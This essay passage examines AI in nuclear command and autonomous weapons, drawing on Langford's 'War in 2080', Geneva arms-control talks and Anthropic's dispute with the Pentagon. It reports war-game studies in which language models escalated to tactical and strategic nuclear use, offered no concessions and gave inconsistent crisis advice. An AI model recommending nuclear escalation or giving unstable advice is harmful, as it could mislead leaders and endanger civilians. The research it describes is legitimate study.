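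AI is therefore more likely to weaken confidence in a second strike than to remove it. That could still be dangerous, because a government that merely suspects its missiles are visible may put them on higher alert or plan to launch them on the first warning. Ordinary weapons can create the same fear. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, using 117 small drones it had smuggled into Russia.

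### Who decides to launch

Leaders who trust their forces to survive an attack can take time to check a warning before they retaliate. Without that trust, they will want a faster decision, which a machine could provide. Missile tracking therefore bears on whether machines should have any part in launching missiles.

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and had no means of verification. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made a similar promise, all except Israel and North Korea.

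Two years later, the governments have kept the principle but done little to build on it. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more decisions than the 2024 statement but requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

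A day before Bessent spoke, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February. Perry World House points out that governments have still not formally ruled out letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

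The promises also differ in what they cover. In a 2022 paper described by SIPRI (2025), the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. The US-Chinese statement covers only the decision itself, so it would allow AI to detect an attack, judge how serious it is and draw up the list of responses. Kimball worries about these uses. He expects AI to leave less time for judgement, and fears that leaders under stress will trust an AI assessment that appears certain over their own doubts, a tendency known as automation bias.

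On 9 November 1979, the year Langford's book was published, someone loaded a training exercise into an American warning computer, and screens showed a huge Soviet attack. Officers compared this with the satellite and radar data, found no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes. This human check worked because the officers had a separate source of information. If one AI system had combined all the data, the officers would have had less to compare.

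There is also an argument for automating retaliation, which is that it makes the threat easier to believe. A leader whose country has already been destroyed may see no point in retaliating, and an enemy may count on that, but a machine would retaliate anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But the threat is believable because nobody can stop the machine, so nobody could stop it from launching after a false alarm either.

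### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models are more likely to advise leaders than to replace them, so researchers have begun to study what the models recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

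Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Strategic nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two happened when the accident rule escalated already extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

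The design probably encouraged some of this. The models competed for territory, every game had a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The study had only 21 games, no people played the same game for comparison, and the companies have since released newer models. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

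Jensen and colleagues got very different numbers from a larger experiment. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although threats were much more common. Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, so the set-up must explain much of the gap. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent to beat or territory to lose.

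The researchers' more worrying finding is that the models gave inconsistent advice. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree just as much. But a leader with a few minutes to decide would probably ask only once, and so wouldn't find out that the same question could produce the opposite advice.

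## Computers and the decision to kill

A president who consults a language model can still ignore its advice, but nobody has that chance with an autonomous weapon, which picks its own targets. None of the published quotations from *War in 2080* discusses whether people should build such weapons, although the publishers hinted at related subjects.

### What the book says about machines

The jacket text for one edition of Langford's book advertises the "military hardware and software of future wars in space" and "bionic people able to become part of the weapons and machines". The jacket of the first British edition, which Langford reprints, mentions neither. Nor does a bookseller's partial list of the book's chapters, which includes nuclear war, war in near space and "additions to the arsenal". Williams doesn't mention computers or robots in his detailed review, even when he lists what the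 book left out.

The only computers in the errata sheet are on a starship travelling so close to the speed of light that the stars look too distorted to recognise. Langford added that "computers are needed to decipher the galactic map". They work out the ship's position, much as a cruise missile's computer did by matching terrain. His "intelligent" interceptors do more than navigate, because they home in on a moving target, but he doesn't suggest that they would decide what counts as a target.

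Wiring a soldier's brain to a weapon is nearly the opposite of making the weapon autonomous, because the soldier still decides and the machine only carries out the decision faster. The gain in speed would be small, because the wire would save only the time that nerves and muscles need to pull the trigger. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal and much longer to judge whether a target is the right one.

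Langford's later chapters raise the problem of machine decisions, whether or not he discussed it. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a request from a weapon there for permission to fire would take at least six minutes to get an answer from Earth. Near the closest star beyond the Sun, the delay would be more than eight years. Any weapon that far away needs a crew on board or has to decide for itself whether to fire.

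Such weapons already existed on Earth. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, lay on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine that matched its settings. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that followed in 1980, could detect, track and shoot at missiles approaching a ship without an operator's approval. Both fit today's definition of an autonomous weapon.

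### Forecasts of machines at war

Other writers of the period made machine decisions their main subject. In 1968 Nigel Calder, a former editor of *New Scientist*, published *Unless Peace Comes*, a collection of experts' forecasts about new weapons. In it, the engineer Meredith Thring wrote about military robots. Harvey Wheeler, a political scientist who had co-written *Fail-Safe*, a novel about an accidental nuclear attack, wrote about the computers that governments would use to assess the strategic balance. He feared that they would recommend a pre-emptive attack and that leaders would be unable to check the reasoning.

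An example shows how this could happen without a malfunction. Suppose a computer rates the damage to its own side at 100 if the enemy attacks first, and at 40 if its own side attacks first and the enemy retaliates with weakened forces. Attacking first then has the lower expected damage once the chance of an enemy attack passes 40%. The enemy's computer uses the same figures, so each computer raises its estimate of that chance when it calculates that the other side may be close to the threshold. Both computers could recommend war although neither government wanted one.

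The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described a different mechanism in his 1983 essay *Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century*, which he wrote as a summary of a military history from the future. In it, aircraft and tanks become so expensive that armies can afford fewer of them, while soldiers remain vulnerable. Engineers then notice that insects do complicated things with very small nervous systems, and that most of a soldier's work doesn't require intelligence either. They build swarms of tiny machines that act on something like instinct. A swarm can keep working after losing most of its members, and a nuclear bomb is a poor weapon against it. Eventually countries attack each other in ways that look like natural disasters, so nobody can tell whether there is a war.

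Langford also wrote about artificial earthquakes and tsunamis, but he started from physics and liked to ask how much energy a weapon needs. That question is more useful for destroying planets than for killing people, which takes very little energy if the attacker knows where they are. The 0.3 tons of TNT that Langford allotted to each victim of a nuclear war contains as much energy as 600,000 rifle bullets. Most of a nuclear weapon's energy misses people, and Lem's swarm needs so little because each machine finds its own target. Langford came close to this idea with his tiny "intelligent" interceptors, but in the passages available online he suggests them only for shooting down cruise missiles.

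Physical limits also apply to Lem's forecast. An insect-sized robot can carry only enough energy for a few minutes of flight, which is one reason the drones over Ukraine weigh kilograms.

Frank Barnaby's *The Automated Battlefield* (1986) came closest to the book that Langford might have written about computers. Barnaby had also worked as a physicist at Aldermaston, in the 1950s. According to a review in *Publishers Weekly*, he believed that war could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years. He also discussed whether machines could tell combatants from civilians. The 30 years ended in 2016 and people still do most of the fighting, but whether machines can make that distinction has become central to the debate on military AI.

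### The argument over autonomous weapons

The best-known proposal for regulating autonomous weapons is narrower than the ban on "killer robots" that campaigners often speak of. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, has argued for banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would restrict the rest by limiting what they can attack, where and for how long. A Phalanx firing at missiles over the open sea would probably remain legal.

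The case for such limits begins with existing law, which requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, spare anyone who is surrendering or badly wounded, and call off an attack if it would do excessive harm to civilians. The ICRC and many lawyers think these judgements depend too much on context to leave to software. Defenders of the weapons, such as the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, reply that human soldiers make the same judgements badly when frightened, tired or angry, and that a machine can hold its fire until the target is certain, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it first. A small drone that hits the right vehicle may also kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage.

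This defence runs together two kinds of precision: hitting the chosen target and choosing the right one. Suppose that a program correctly classifies 95% of the people it sees:

- In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it picks out 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so five out of six of its targets are civilians.
- On a stretch of front line with 9,900 soldiers and 100 civilians, it picks out 9,405 soldiers and five civilians.

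The program is the same in both places, so a single accuracy figure from the manufacturer is little help in predicting how many civilians the weapon would kill. The example supports limiting where commanders may use the weapons but not banning them everywhere, although some soldiers on the front line would be wounded or trying to surrender.

Speed is the other main military argument for letting machines decide to kill. The computer scientist Gregory Rawlins wrote in *Moths to the Flame* (1996), "War is now beginning to cycle at electronic speeds". He expected people to hand over more and more decisions until the only one left was whether to deploy a machine at all. Jamming has strengthened the case for autonomy, because a drone that chooses its own target can keep working after it loses contact with its operator.

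Defenses against a missile seconds away clearly need to act fast, and few campaigners object to machines that shoot down missiles. A weapon hunting for people in a town has a less obvious need to decide in a fraction of a second. If both sides automate their attacks, neither gains time to think, and a mistake can spread through a group of weapons before anyone notices. Supporters of automation answer that a country whose enemy has automated may have to do the same. That is a good reason to want a treaty that binds both sides, provided somebody can check compliance. Checking would be difficult because a software update could allow a drone that waits for approval to attack without it.

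Keeping a person involved does not guarantee human control either. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Opponents of autonomous weapons can cite the machine's mistake, while supporters can cite the failure of human approval to correct it. A rule requiring only that a person approve the launch would not have prevented the deaths, because the crew did approve it.

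It may also be unclear whom to punish. A war crime usually requires intent or at least knowledge of the risk, and a commander whose weapon unexpectedly attacks a school may have had neither. The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for activating a weapon, as they are for firing artillery, but this is convincing only if they could have foreseen roughly what the weapon would do. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons for this reason.

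### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block any decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others prevented any progress towards binding rules at the December 2021 review conference.

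Prospects looked better in 2026. A group of government experts spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript (2026). It reached consensus partly by leaving open whether the agreement would be binding. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate from the draft. They included 66 members of the convention, a little over half, which would be enough to win a vote but not enough under a consensus rule.

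The next review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set an end-of-year deadline for doing so. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers such as the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites reports that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

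Delegates reached a deal at 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, with a group of experts reporting back in 2028. The decision neither mentions nor rules out a legally binding instrument. Stanciuc reports that several countries that wanted firm rules gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

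Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a pessimistic view of it. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later, in *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council, Spoljaric (2026) argued that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

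The United States took two positions that are hard to reconcile. The day before the Geneva deal, its Treasury secretary announced the understanding with China on keeping humans involved, but its diplomats in Geneva opposed making any such principle binding. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997 after talks under the convention had produced only partial limits. More than 160 countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness, since the countries developing them fastest would be the least likely to sign. Still, the landmine ban reduced production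 and trade even among some countries that never joined.

According to ABC News, activists say drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not on a large scale. They may be widespread by 2028, and governments seldom give up weapons their armies rely on.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Without a treaty, an AI supplier can still try to set its own limits. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers whose products might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems.

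Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that autonomous weapons might one day be essential for national defence but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. There is a democratic argument for this, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a company. But the United States has no law against autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" lets the Pentagon alone decide whether the AI is reliable enough.

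The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

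Every developer can influence the models it trains, so the government could use the same argument against any AI company it distrusts. That gives other suppliers a reason not to ask for limits. Neither court had to decide whether a machine should choose whom to kill.

A large language model is also unlikely to be used to fly a small drone, which needs a much smaller image-recognition program. The military is more likely to use Claude to sort intelligence and suggest targets. An officer who approved 300 suggestions in a ten-hour shift would have two minutes for each. The system would not count as an autonomous weapon, because a person would approve every attack, but the officer would have little more time than the Patriot crew did.

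### Langford on thinking machines

Langford wrote about intelligent machines again after 1979, though seldom in connection with war. *The Third Millennium* (1985), a history of the future, includes artificial intelligence and self-driving cars. Brian Stableford started the project with an emphasis on biology and society, and Langford says on his web page for the book that he contributed the speculation about physics and technology. The arms race in the book ends in the 22nd century, which Kirkus Reviews credits to "cool heads and a cold economy", without mentioning machines.

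In 1998 Langford wrote a comic column for the technology magazine *T3* called *What if ... computers found a use for humanity?* It starts with *Wolfbane*, a 1959 novel by Frederik Pohl and Cyril Kornbluth in which aliens wire human beings into their technology as switches. These are the "bionic people" of the jacket text, but with the machine in charge. Langford then borrows Richard Dawkins's idea that genes use bodies to copy themselves, and suggests that computers might be using people in the same way to produce better computers. His main evidence is that Microsoft's programmers write such bloated software that everyone has to buy new hardware.

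The column ends with a prediction from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872): "Among themselves the machines will war eternally, but they will still require man". Langford presents this as a forecast of the rivalry between PC and Mac users.

Langford was more sceptical in his interview with Richards in the late 2000s. He compared strong AI, meaning robots that could hold a sensible conversation and understand cartoons in the *New Yorker*, to fusion power, because it always seemed close but never got any closer. Language models can now hold a sensible conversation and understand many of the cartoons.

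In the same interview he repeated his "realistic version" of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's fictional robots may not harm any human being, whereas Langford's spare "authorised government personnel", kill intruders, and defend themselves with lethal weapons "because a robot is bloody expensive". He was making fun of military buyers, and the joke doesn't show what he would want in a treaty. His point about price is out of date, since Ukraine's interceptor drones are cheap enough to be destroyed along with their targets.
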